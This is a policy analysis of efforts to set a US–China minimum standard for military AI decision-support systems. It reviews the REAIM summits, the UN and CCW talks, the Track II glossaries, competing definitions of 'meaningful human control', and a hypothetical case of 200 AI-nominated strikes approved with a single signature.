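The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first drew some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) notes that every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia agreed to its Call to Action. No other REAIM summit document has been signed by both the United States and China. One clause, quoted by Courthouse News, commits states to ensuring that "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI in the military domain". This makes humans accountable for a strike, but a commander can be accountable without having looked at the evidence for it.

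At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 30 of the governments present, including China's, did not back the outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, according to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*. The Blueprint, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), goes further than the Call to Action in several places. It lists decision-support systems for combat among the uses that "deserve particular policy attention", and says that personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" the software's output. It also calls for human control over everything critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted human control over the decision itself but made no commitment about the information leading up to it, so the broader wording may have been one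 of China's reasons for not endorsing the Blueprint.

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed its document, Pathways to Action, at the time, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine. Pathways to Action says that "AI-enabled decision support systems should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement." It adds that the right degree of human involvement depends on the operational context, what the system does, its technical characteristics, its risks and benefits, and human factors "such as training and fatigue".

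Washington's published objections to international rules on AI concern the UN. Explaining a vote there in November 2025, the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Pathways to Action creates no institution, so this objection hardly applies to it. A general turn away from multilateral commitments better explains why the United States did not endorse it, since Washington had endorsed both earlier documents under Biden.

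Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarizes the reasons Jin Liang of the *Beijing Daily* has offered for both refusals. Jin says the United States fears that rules would slow deployment and make it lose its lead, and that it would rather write standards with allies than with China. This is a Chinese newspaper's view of a rival's motives, but the point about deployment is consistent with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

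Jin says that China objected to vague phrases such as "responsible use" and to the lack of any mechanism to offset the advantage of countries that started early. China is also catching up quickly and wants room to keep developing and fielding its own systems. It signed the modest Call to Action but refused the two more specific documents that followed, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about vagueness and fits better with the wish for room. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the 2026 process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even in a non-binding text.

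Jin and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government might be safer if all held back but none wants to hold back alone. Jin adds that the secrecy around military AI makes it very hard to check whether a rival has kept its word. Better wording in an agreement can't solve this problem.

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) points out that Pathways to Action omits three of the five main recommendations of REAIM's own expert commission: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. By the end of the third summit, no host had come forward for a fourth. RSIS thinks any further summit should work on carrying out the existing outcome documents instead of producing new ones.

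### The General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the two General Assembly resolutions on AI in the military domain. The second passed in December 2025, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voting against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In the committee vote on the first resolution a year earlier, only Russia and North Korea were opposed. United Nations records show six abstentions in that vote, and China did not abstain. Klare notes that the United States had voted for the first resolution. On the day it opposed the second, it also voted against a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command.

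Neither resolution sets a standard. The first encouraged states to deal with the risks and opportunities of military AI and to share knowledge with developing countries. The second set up an exchange of views, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that this was the first meeting on military AI under UN auspices and that the United States did not attend.

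This meeting dealt with decision support, which the older talks on autonomous weapons did not. Participants worried that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement, and that software errors could lead to escalation or civilian deaths. The strictest remedy they considered was a binding ban on AI in targeting, which would end Maven as it now works. They also considered exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative rejected anything binding, and the participants agreed on little except that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the following months to prepare options for the General Assembly's autumn session.

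The UN now has a forum for discussing decision-support systems, but no body with a mandate to negotiate on them. One of the two countries with the most at stake did not attend the forum's only session so far.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have spent much longer on autonomous weapons. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

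An expert group worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft of what a possible instrument might contain. At the start of the group's March 2026 session, just over 40 states wanted to begin negotiations on that draft. By the end of the week more than 70 did, after a group of African states joined the call, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization. The chair told a preparatory meeting that the expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations transcript).

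The treaty's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, but the parties instead gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Campaigners quoted by Texas Public Radio mainly blamed Russia, but also the United States, for blocking stronger wording.

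China's position is less clear. When the General Assembly called in December 2025 for completing the expert group's draft "with a view to future negotiations", the United States voted against and China abstained.

The main limitation of these talks for a standard on decision support is that they concern weapons that strike without human approval, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. They therefore do not cover decision-support systems such as Maven.

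An agreement in Geneva could make this gap more important. If a future instrument bans weapons that nobody can control and puts strict conditions on other autonomous weapons, an army could try to avoid the conditions by adding an approval button to an autonomous weapon and employing someone to press it every few seconds. The weapon would then formally be a decision-support system. Rules for autonomous weapons therefore need a companion standard for what counts as a real human decision, and no negotiations on one are under way.

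### Clauses that could become requirements

Some sentences in the Political Declaration and Pathways to Action are already close to a minimum standard. A sentence qualifies as one if two inspectors with access to the same records would agree on whether an army had complied with it.

Measure H of the declaration says that military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses". For example, an army might approve the launcher detector in writing for satellite images of open ground without snow. An inspector could then compare the approval with the system's logs and find any use in winter. Pathways to Action has a similar provision, which links systems to "defined use cases" for which they "have been tested and validated".

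Measure I calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing" within those uses and across a system's whole life. Two inspectors could easily disagree about what counts as rigorous, because the measure sets no pass mark and does not say who runs the tests. The reference to a system's whole life is more useful, because a drafter could turn it into a rule against using a replacement model until it has passed the same tests as the old one. Such a rule would have required a dated test report for each new model when the Pentagon moved Maven off Claude within months.

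Measure J includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A headquarters can demonstrate this in an exercise by switching the system off and timing how long the staff take to resume work without it.

Pathways to Action adds several provisions that an inspector could check from documents:

- a "structured training and familiarisation phase" before personnel use a system in operations
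- audit trails, from which an investigator could reconstruct what was on the officer's screen at the moment of approval
- a named national official responsible for military AI, which even an outsider could confirm from a ministry's website.

An inspector could not use much of the remaining wording to check compliance. "Appropriate human involvement" leaves each army to decide what is appropriate. "Support, not replace" states the right aim but gives no way to tell support from replacement. If an officer approves 200 proposed targets in an hour and rejects none, the software may have been excellent or the officer may have stopped checking. The factors that follow in the same paragraph are more promising, since an army can measure fatigue and training and could limit the length of a shift.

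The Seoul phrase about being able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" outputs combines a property of the software, traceability, with an attitude among its users, trust. An inspector can check whether each recommendation links back to the original image. Trust is desirable only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. An army that trained its officers to trust outputs more, and then measured their trust, might be measuring automation bias.

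Pathways to Action invites states to "consider" risk assessments before deployment, so a government could comply by considering them and deciding not to carry them out. It qualifies other passages with phrases such as "where appropriate" and "consistent with national security".

Another weakness is that each country does almost all the checking of its own systems. Under Measure F, a country's "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit how the software was built. Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the declaration, but each decides what that is. Pathways to Action suggests voluntary visits and exchanges. A US–China standard built from these clauses would give each military something definite to check in its own systems, but the other side would have to take its word that it had done so.

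### What China proposes

In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to the previous review conference of the conventional weapons treaty. China urged governments, particularly major powers, to use military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also wanted weapons to stay under human control and rules to be made multilaterally, with developing countries taking part.

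China's position has changed little since. In A Coruña, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department, again asked countries to abandon the "obsession with absolute military advantage" and to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control, according to Geopolitechs' translation. Li also called for "tiered and categorized management" and for governance frameworks and standards based on broad consensus, and asked countries to support the UN in "playing its due role". At the Security Council in September 2026, China called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety, while the United States rejected global governance, according to Сизов. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, said the opposing view helped certain major powers preserve their technological superiority through monopoly.

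These statements are as general as the REAIM language China has criticized, and "relevant weapon systems" may not include software that only gives advice. But three phrases in Li's statement would be useful in a negotiation. Tiered management could mean strict tests for software that nominates targets and lighter ones for software that schedules fuel deliveries, as a sensible minimum standard would require. China also told the summit that it would "maintain policy transparency", and an American negotiator could ask it to start by publishing its rules on who must approve an AI-proposed target. Li also used the word "standards", which the American side avoided in Geneva in 2024.

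An American drafter would do better to use the content of measures H and I without naming the Political Declaration as their source. China has no known objection to testing software for defined uses, but it would find it much harder to sign a text presented as the Political Declaration. The Trump administration also has little reason to revive a Biden initiative by name.

### Two countries first, or the UN first

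The practical case for starting with two countries is strong. The General Assembly has no mandate to negotiate on decision support. The autonomous weapons talks do not cover it, and they will run until 2028 under a rule that lets Russia block any result. The United States also rejects the UN as a venue. When the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 for a scientific panel on AI, with China in favour, an American diplomat said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (AP, 2026). But Washington has agreed to a dialogue with Beijing and has put a senior official in charge of it. Two governments can also show each other test methods or incident reports that neither would share with all 193 UN members.

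China's preference for the UN seems to be less of an obstacle to bilateral agreements than one would expect from its speeches. China agreed bilaterally to both the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons and the September 2026 dialogue. Its record in wider forums is mixed, since it abstained on autonomous weapons in 2025 and declined to endorse the last two REAIM documents. The UN may appeal to Beijing partly because it is unlikely to limit Chinese systems soon, but Beijing probably also sincerely wants a say in rules that Washington would otherwise write.

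Smaller states have good reasons to object to a private US–China deal. Many of them are more likely than either great power to have such systems used on their territory, or to buy them later. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) favours the UN General Assembly as a forum for talks because every member state can take part there, along with the Red Cross, campaign groups, scientists and industry. It argues that existing talks on autonomous weapons have neglected human rights law, the spread of weapons to new users and the danger of regional arms races. A US–China text would very likely neglect them too, because the two governments' shared worry is a war with each other. It might also set a low standard that other armies then cite as the accepted one.

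Some governments also resent technological monopoly. In November 2026, 79 states supported a Russian resolution in another General Assembly committee on wider access to AI, with 57 against and 42 abstaining, according to Сизов. The resolution excluded military uses, including targeting, but the vote suggests that many governments would see a standard written by the two leading AI powers as a way to protect their lead, especially if meeting it required expensive testing that only those two could afford.

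Leaving the work to other countries has not gone well either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* notes that the United States and China sent much smaller delegations to the REAIM summit in A Coruña than to the one in Seoul, and that other governments are reluctant to sign principles the two powers might oppose because they are unsure about relations with them. RSIS is more hopeful that middle powers can keep REAIM going. They probably can, but an agreement without the United States or China would leave out the two militaries whose systems are most likely to misread each other.

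On balance, the two governments should start by themselves, with a short text on testing and human review, written so that others can join. They could present it at the next UN exchange, use definitions that smaller armies can apply, and offer help with testing, which the Seoul and A Coruña documents already encourage as capacity-building. There is a small precedent for moving ideas between bilateral and multilateral talks. At the 2026 summit, UNIDIR (2026) highlighted the unofficial dialogue on AI and security between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution as an example of confidence-building, although neither government signed the summit's document.

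## Setting up the talks: negotiators, agenda and definitions

Before they can draft a standard for decision-support systems, the US and China have to choose negotiators, decide which risks to discuss first and find out whether they mean the same thing by "human control". So far they have only chosen the negotiators, and trade was the main factor in that choice.

### Finance officials, diplomats, officers and engineers

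Bessent and He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue because it grew out of their economic talks. Lonergan notes that their September session took place in JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. Both can reach their presidents quickly and offer economic concessions to keep a difficult conversation going, but neither commands anyone who uses targeting software.

China has an obvious alternative in its foreign ministry's arms control department, which handles AI alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The United States has no single equivalent and divides the subject among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, so a Chinese diplomat with a question about Maven might need answers from several of them. Diplomats know what their governments have already promised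 and can negotiate a text, but they cannot change how officers use decision-support systems.

Defence ministries write the orders, the training rules and the purchasing conditions. China's has at least taken a public position. In March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand that American companies allow unrestricted use of their AI, so Beijing conceded little by saying this. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, propose that the two presidents have their armed forces work out principles for military AI in the recently revived military talks. The drawback of leaving this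 to officers is that they have the most secrets to protect and the most to lose from limits.

In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) call for more scientists in unofficial and semi-official talks, with a key role for the US national laboratories. They work at one of those laboratories, Sandia, and name its monitoring centre as a suitable host. Their reason is still a good one: talks without technical people may miss both the problems and the workable solutions. Engineers, for example, know what a test can measure.

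The standard example of mismatched delegations is the 2024 Geneva talks, where American specialists faced Chinese diplomats. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) warned in July that another mismatch could occur, because rumours suggested Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body. They recommend that Washington match China's seniority and also bring qualified specialists from the relevant agencies.

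| Negotiators | What they can commit to | What they know best | How the wrong choice shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and trade officials | Meetings, information channels, economic concessions | Companies, chips, sanctions | The talks cover hackers and terrorists but never targeting, or stop when a tariff dispute starts |
| Foreign ministries | The wording of a joint text | Earlier promises and the other side's objections | Both armies already comply with the text on the day of signature |
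| Defence ministries | Orders, training, purchasing rules | How officers use the software | Secrecy removes every useful detail, or there is no text |
| Technical experts | Nothing on their own authority | What a test can and cannot show | A sound test method that no commander has to use |

MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange of technical practices, not a negotiation by any of these groups. They advise against aiming even for shared norms, and they want neither side to make its own precautions depend on the other's. Engineers with some political backing would be enough for such an exchange. A minimum standard also requires someone who can order an army to stop using a system that falls below it.

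The most practical arrangement is probably to leave Bessent and He in charge of the dialogue and add a military working group below them. Arms-control diplomats could chair it, and each delegation should include an officer from a targeting staff and an engineer who tests the software. Outsiders could judge fairly well how serious the effort is from the delegation lists, as they could in 2024, when neither list included a defence ministry.

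### Ranking the risks

A working group could easily spend its first year arguing about what to discuss. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution think tank in Washington, argues in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the two governments should first agree on a method for ranking the dangers. She published the proposal in November 2025 with replies from one American and two Chinese experts.

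The proposal starts with a model of an "AI-powered military crisis", a four-phase encounter between states. It uses a hypothetical sinking at sea to show how the phases connect.

1. *Initiation.* Software fails, or a government uses it in a provocative or dangerous way, knowingly or not. Here, an American classifier labels a Chinese coastguard cutter as a missile boat.
2. *Action.* The military system does something that other states can observe. A missile hits the cutter.
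3. *Effect.* The action kills people or damages infrastructure, military forces or the environment. The cutter sinks with its crew.
4. *Response.* The injured state limits the damage, fights back or retaliates. If China uses its own AI to pick targets for the retaliation, another software error can start the cycle again.

Sisson divides technical failures into errors engineers can identify, errors they cannot, and signals distorted by natural causes. Government uses fall into four types, depending on whether a state disrupts or destroys something and whether it does so intentionally or through an accident or unauthorised act. Sisson uses "governance" for rules that make a crisis less likely and "preparedness" for measures that reduce the harm once one has begun. A testing standard would be governance, and an incident channel would be mostly preparedness.

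Decision-support systems do not fit this model well. In the example, an officer saw the label "missile boat" and approved the strike. The classifier failed, but the strike was also an intentional act of the US government, and China would see only the intentional act. The model has no separate phase for the human decision that turns a software error into an order, which a rule on human review is meant to govern. Negotiators who adopt the four phases should add this decision between initiation and action.

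Sisson offers three ways to rank dangers. The first is by *risk*, the probability of an event multiplied by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered crisis. The second is by *volume*, the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis, which leaves out scenarios that nobody foresees. The third is by *maturity*, with the systems closest to military use ranked first, but this ranking has to be revised whenever the technology develops faster or slower than expected. Governments can combine any of these with the severity of harm to civilians.

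The ranking method affects which system comes first. Suppose the candidates are software that nominates conventional targets and software that interprets warnings of a nuclear attack. Target nomination ranks first by maturity, since US forces have already used Maven in a war, and probably by volume too, since a mistaken nomination can cause trouble anywhere that forces operate. Nuclear warning ranks first by seriousness, but its rank by risk is unknown because the probability of an error is unknown.

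Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing, agrees that the probability cannot be calculated yet, because too little data exists on real failures of military AI. Sun considers maturity the most usable method but worries that an immature technology could suddenly enter service. The proposed compromise is to start with systems that are close to deployment and keep watching the others. Sun also wants a detailed log of errors, sorted by type and impact, which might eventually supply some of the missing data.

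Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, doubts that method is the main obstacle. Xiao sees the two countries as being in a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to make itself safer make the other feel less safe. The only way out, in Xiao's view, is to rebuild basic trust. Xiao still likes the ranking exercise because it is academic and technical, so officials can begin it before they trust each other.

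In the American reply, Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, points out that agreement on priorities does not make a danger governable. It is hard to tell military AI from civilian AI, or a drone with AI from one without it. Proving the difference may require a country to disclose so much that it exposes weaknesses to spies. This problem is especially severe for decision-support systems, which may be just software on a headquarters computer. Kahl therefore proposes steps that reveal little, such as compiling a joint list of failure types and exchanging testing principles and process documents, but no code.

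Feasibility should therefore be a fourth consideration in the ranking. Target nomination is feasible enough to be a reasonable early topic if the talks begin with how each army checks its software and leave out what the software can do.

### Nuclear first, conventional next

Stokes and Remler propose a different order. Working-level experts would take up the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons and decide what human control means in practice, and the two countries would also open talks on conventional weapons. They give two example questions for those talks: what happens if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, and what happens if one country's autonomous ship collides with the other's.

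They expect critics to say that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China, and they concede that China has a poor record on earlier commitments, including a 2015 cybersecurity deal. They answer that Washington already has a policy on military AI and can explain it without giving up any capability. This is a good argument for talks but a weaker one for a standard, which would be of little use if it never required either army to change anything.

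CNAS also calls military AI the "most tractable" AI issue between the two countries, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. The Beijing summit later that month did not support this assessment, since neither government mentioned military use when describing the new dialogue.

Sun has since recommended deepening principles that the two governments already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues" (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Other nuclear powers could adopt the 2024 sentence, and unofficial talks could explore extending it to other strategic systems. This approach would suit Beijing, which could support human control in public without discussing any PLA software. But Sun may also be realistic about what Chinese officials are allowed to discuss.

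The nuclear sentence is the only written statement on military decisions that the two sides share, so it makes sense to begin there. Delaying conventional talks until the nuclear ones succeed would be a mistake, because nuclear systems are the most secret and conventional targeting software is already in use. Both sets of talks first need a shared understanding of what it means for a human to control a decision.

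Agreeing on definitions is harder than it sounds. In their replies to Sisson, Sun and Xiao both want the US and China to agree on "red lines", but Sun means military uses of AI that nobody may pursue, while Xiao means sensitive subjects on which the two countries cannot cooperate. Sun and Xiao work at the same centre and were writing for the same publication, so two rival governments should expect wider differences over terms.

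### What the unofficial dialogues found

Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS have run talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since October 2019, and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The Chinese participants include people closer to the armed forces than anyone on the official delegation lists. CISS's glossary group, for instance, had two retired senior colonels and two professors from the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA institution that developed the "digital chief of staff".

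Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a webinar with participants in the dialogue, explains how the teams kept talking while relations worsened. The teams published nothing for the first few years. Before early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, thinks these memos were among its most useful products because they made it harder for either government to believe its rival was ignorant of the dangers, a belief that would give it a reason to cut corners itself.

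The teams also worked through fictional crises, sometimes in mixed American and Chinese groups. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the scenarios, made sure either country could have caused the accident. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and each learned from the other's choices what the other feared.

According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the participants had agreed by 2024 that AI-enabled weapons should follow the laws of war and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl, who leads the American team, said with pride that Biden and Xi later endorsed the nuclear principle in Lima. The dialogue may well have helped to persuade Beijing, but the evidence comes from people with an interest in crediting it. It deserves less credit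 for the American position, which Washington had announced in 2022.

The most tangible results are the glossaries. The Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and they reached a "joint interpretation" of 25, according to CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024). Each team then published its own definitions in August 2024. In February 2025, the teams proposed another 20 terms about risk, and each team defined nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

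The teams chose not to merge the two glossaries. Dong Ting, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said at the webinar that the group's purpose was to find out why the two sides define terms differently. The work was quick by diplomatic standards. Xiao noted that the five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council needed ten years for the joint glossary of nuclear terms they published in 2022. But parallel definitions cannot serve as a standard, since each army could follow its own.

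The non-governmental organisation INHR convened a second unofficial dialogue in Thailand in May 2024, at the same time as the official talks in Geneva. For *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, DefenseScoop spoke to two American participants: Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who asked not to be named.

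The former official said that the Chinese participants at first wanted to agree on broad principles, but a role-playing exercise changed their minds. The exercise involved two fictional countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land". One country's weapon hit the other's aircraft and killed the pilot, and the weapon's owner said that an algorithm had made a mistake. The players realised that between the United States and China nobody would believe this explanation unless the owner had already done extensive work on safety standards and openness about the technology. The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". This is one American's account of what Chinese colleagues learned, but the lesson doesn't depend on it, because a promise of human control made before an accident gives the other side nothing to check afterwards.

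The group therefore moved from principles to definitions, and then to guidelines for testing. Shanahan recalled that the two sides had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both "put things down in print". For example, the Chinese might say "platform" where the Americans said "system".

Using numbers did not remove the difficulty. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a 75% safety level, and the Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable. The official may have been joking, but the figure meant nothing unless someone specified what it was a percentage of. A detector that finds 75% of launchers has very different consequences from a missile that hits the right target 75% of the time.

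### "Meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment"

Academics and campaigners most often call the standard they want "meaningful human control". The two glossaries define the term differently, and neither definition is official.

The American definition in Brookings (2024) comes from a primer by the researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. It requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and that the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, make effective control possible.

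The Chinese definition, in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), begins with a note that this is a scholars' term, not an official military one. Under the definition, humans must confirm what the weapon system is doing at critical points, "such as target verification, targeting, and before executing a strike", without relying exclusively on the judgement of sensors or software.

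The American definition concerns the quality of a decision, while the Chinese one mainly concerns its timing. An officer who clicks "confirm" three times without reading anything would arguably satisfy the Chinese wording but clearly fail the American one. An officer who studied a target carefully in the morning and let the attack proceed in the evening might satisfy the American wording but fail the Chinese one, because there was no final confirmation. A combined definition could set requirements for both quality and timing, which would be better than either definition alone.

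Pentagon policy uses a third formula. Directive 3000.09, which Brookings quotes, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It does not specify what levels are appropriate. "Judgment" is also broader than "control", since a commander can exercise it once, when choosing where and when to release a weapon, and have no further control afterwards. This flexibility allows for cases such as a ship defending itself against incoming missiles, when an officer has no time to consider each one. But it also lets the Pentagon decide case by case whether it has complied.

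All three formulas concern weapons, so none directly governs a program that only gives advice. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such programs can contribute to misidentified targets, civilian deaths and escalation even when a human is formally in control. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, go further and argue that once software asks a person to approve a strike, it is too late for the approval to count as control. That is a fair description of an officer facing a queue of hundreds of requests, but it is too sweeping for the case of the launcher at the edge of the wood, where an officer with the original image and ten minutes could still catch a mistake.

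Another entry in the Chinese glossary may help explain the Shenzhen summit. It treats "human control" as another name for "controllability", meaning that people can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate an AI system throughout its life. If Xi meant this when he said AI must remain "under human control", he was describing a property of the technology, while Bessent was describing who takes part in a decision. Each side could then have reported the same conversation honestly in its own terms. The glossary is unofficial and cannot prove what Xi meant, so negotiators should ask what the Chinese side means by the term.

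Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai address this problem in *Advancing human control of military AI*, a Brookings paper published in September 2026. According to The Straits Times, Jiang wants the two governments to adopt a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both could use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. Jiang also proposes red lines around nuclear systems, protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks, and a military hotline for AI incidents. Sisson concentrates on cyberattacks and argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed the paper.

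Jiang has some reason to think Beijing might listen. In November 2025 China published an arms-control white paper with its first chapter on emerging fields such as AI. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang interprets the white paper as a move towards a more active role in arms control.

The case against a single definition is that governments may agree on one by making it vague, which leaves their disagreement unresolved. "Appropriate human involvement" in the A Coruña document is already an example. Dong's argument for keeping the differences visible is strong at the exploratory stage. For a standard, though, Jiang is right, provided the definition lists what a person must see and do. Sun made the related point in 2025 that a state should be able to demonstrate that its control is real, because in many systems with a human nominally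 in charge, that person's role has shrunk to formal approval.

### Two hundred strikes, one signature

In a hypothetical case, software at a headquarters nominates 200 targets, assigns a missile to each and drafts the order. A general spends ten minutes on the package, an average of three seconds per target, and signs. The missiles are launched over the next six hours. Whether a human was involved in these strikes depends on how "involved" is defined.

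| Reading | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A person launched the operation | One human decision before it starts | Passes |
| People can stop it ("controllability" in the Chinese glossary) | The power to supervise, suspend or terminate | Passes if headquarters can still cancel launches |
| Pentagon policy, applied by analogy | A system that allows "appropriate" judgement | Depends on what the Pentagon considers appropriate |
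| "Meaningful human control" in the Chinese glossary | Human confirmation at critical points, including just before a strike | Fails, unless other officers confirmed the targets and checked again before launch |
| "Meaningful human control" in the American glossary | An informed decision, with enough information to ensure lawfulness | Fails if the general's three seconds were the only check |

The last two verdicts could change if staff officers checked the targets. Ten officers who each examined 20 targets, at two minutes per target, would finish in 40 minutes, and the general could reasonably rely on their work. The order would carry the same single signature with or without these checks, so the signature cannot show whether anyone checked the targets.

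In CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li Qiang, a military lawyer in the Tsinghua group, suggests applying to AI two international law tests that courts have used to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it equips or finances the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it directly orders the particular acts. The general has overall control of the software's operation. Effective control is arguable, because the signed order covers all 200 strikes, but it would clearly be absent for a target that the software added afterwards.

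Drafters who borrow from Li should choose the stricter test. In the law on armed groups, the looser test makes more states answerable for more violence, but as a requirement for human control over AI, it would let more armies say they had complied.

"Major military action", the other half of Bessent's description, is just as uncertain. If "major" refers to the whole operation, 200 strikes surely qualify, and the general's signature satisfies the rule. If it refers to each strike, a missile fired at one supply truck is minor, so the rule might cover none of the 200, and the software could have launched them without a signature. An army could then avoid the rule by dividing a large operation into small orders.

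The third possibility is to judge an action by what it might cause. A single strike on a radar that also serves China's nuclear forces could be more dangerous than the other 199 strikes together. On this reading, perhaps five of the 200 targets need a separate human decision, and the general's one signature is not enough for them. This reading best reflects the two governments' shared fear of escalation, but it requires someone to identify those five targets. If the software sorts the list, an error could leave the radar among the supply trucks, without a separate human decision.

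The case contains no secrets, so the two governments could use it at their next session. Each delegation would write down its verdict on the 200 strikes and its reasons, and the two would exchange papers before any discussion, as the Brookings–Tsinghua teams did with their memos on failures. A delegation of finance officials would probably have to send the question home, and the office that answered it would be a good place to look for a negotiator.

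## Choosing between a binding agreement and voluntary commitments

Suppose the two delegations agree that, in the case of the 200 strikes, an officer must look at the original image of the target before anyone approves an attack. They must still decide whether to make this rule legally binding or voluntary, and how each army could show the other that it was complying. The first decision depends on the second, because a government will hesitate to accept a legal duty if it cannot tell whether its rival is fulfilling it. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether each side can check the other's compliance.

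### Five forms of commitment

The image rule could take any of five forms, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. *Parallel statements.* Each government announces the rule as its own policy, in its own words. Neither owes the other anything, and either can drop the rule by issuing a new directive.
2. *A joint declaration.* Both governments publish the same words. This creates no legal duty, but each can quote the text back to the other.
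3. *Confidence-building measures.* The governments also do something, such as exchanging their rules on who reviews targets. CNAS (2021) lists transparency, notification and monitoring as the usual tools.
4. *An executive agreement.* This binds the United States under international law, but the president can conclude it without the Senate, and a later president can leave it just as easily. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice.
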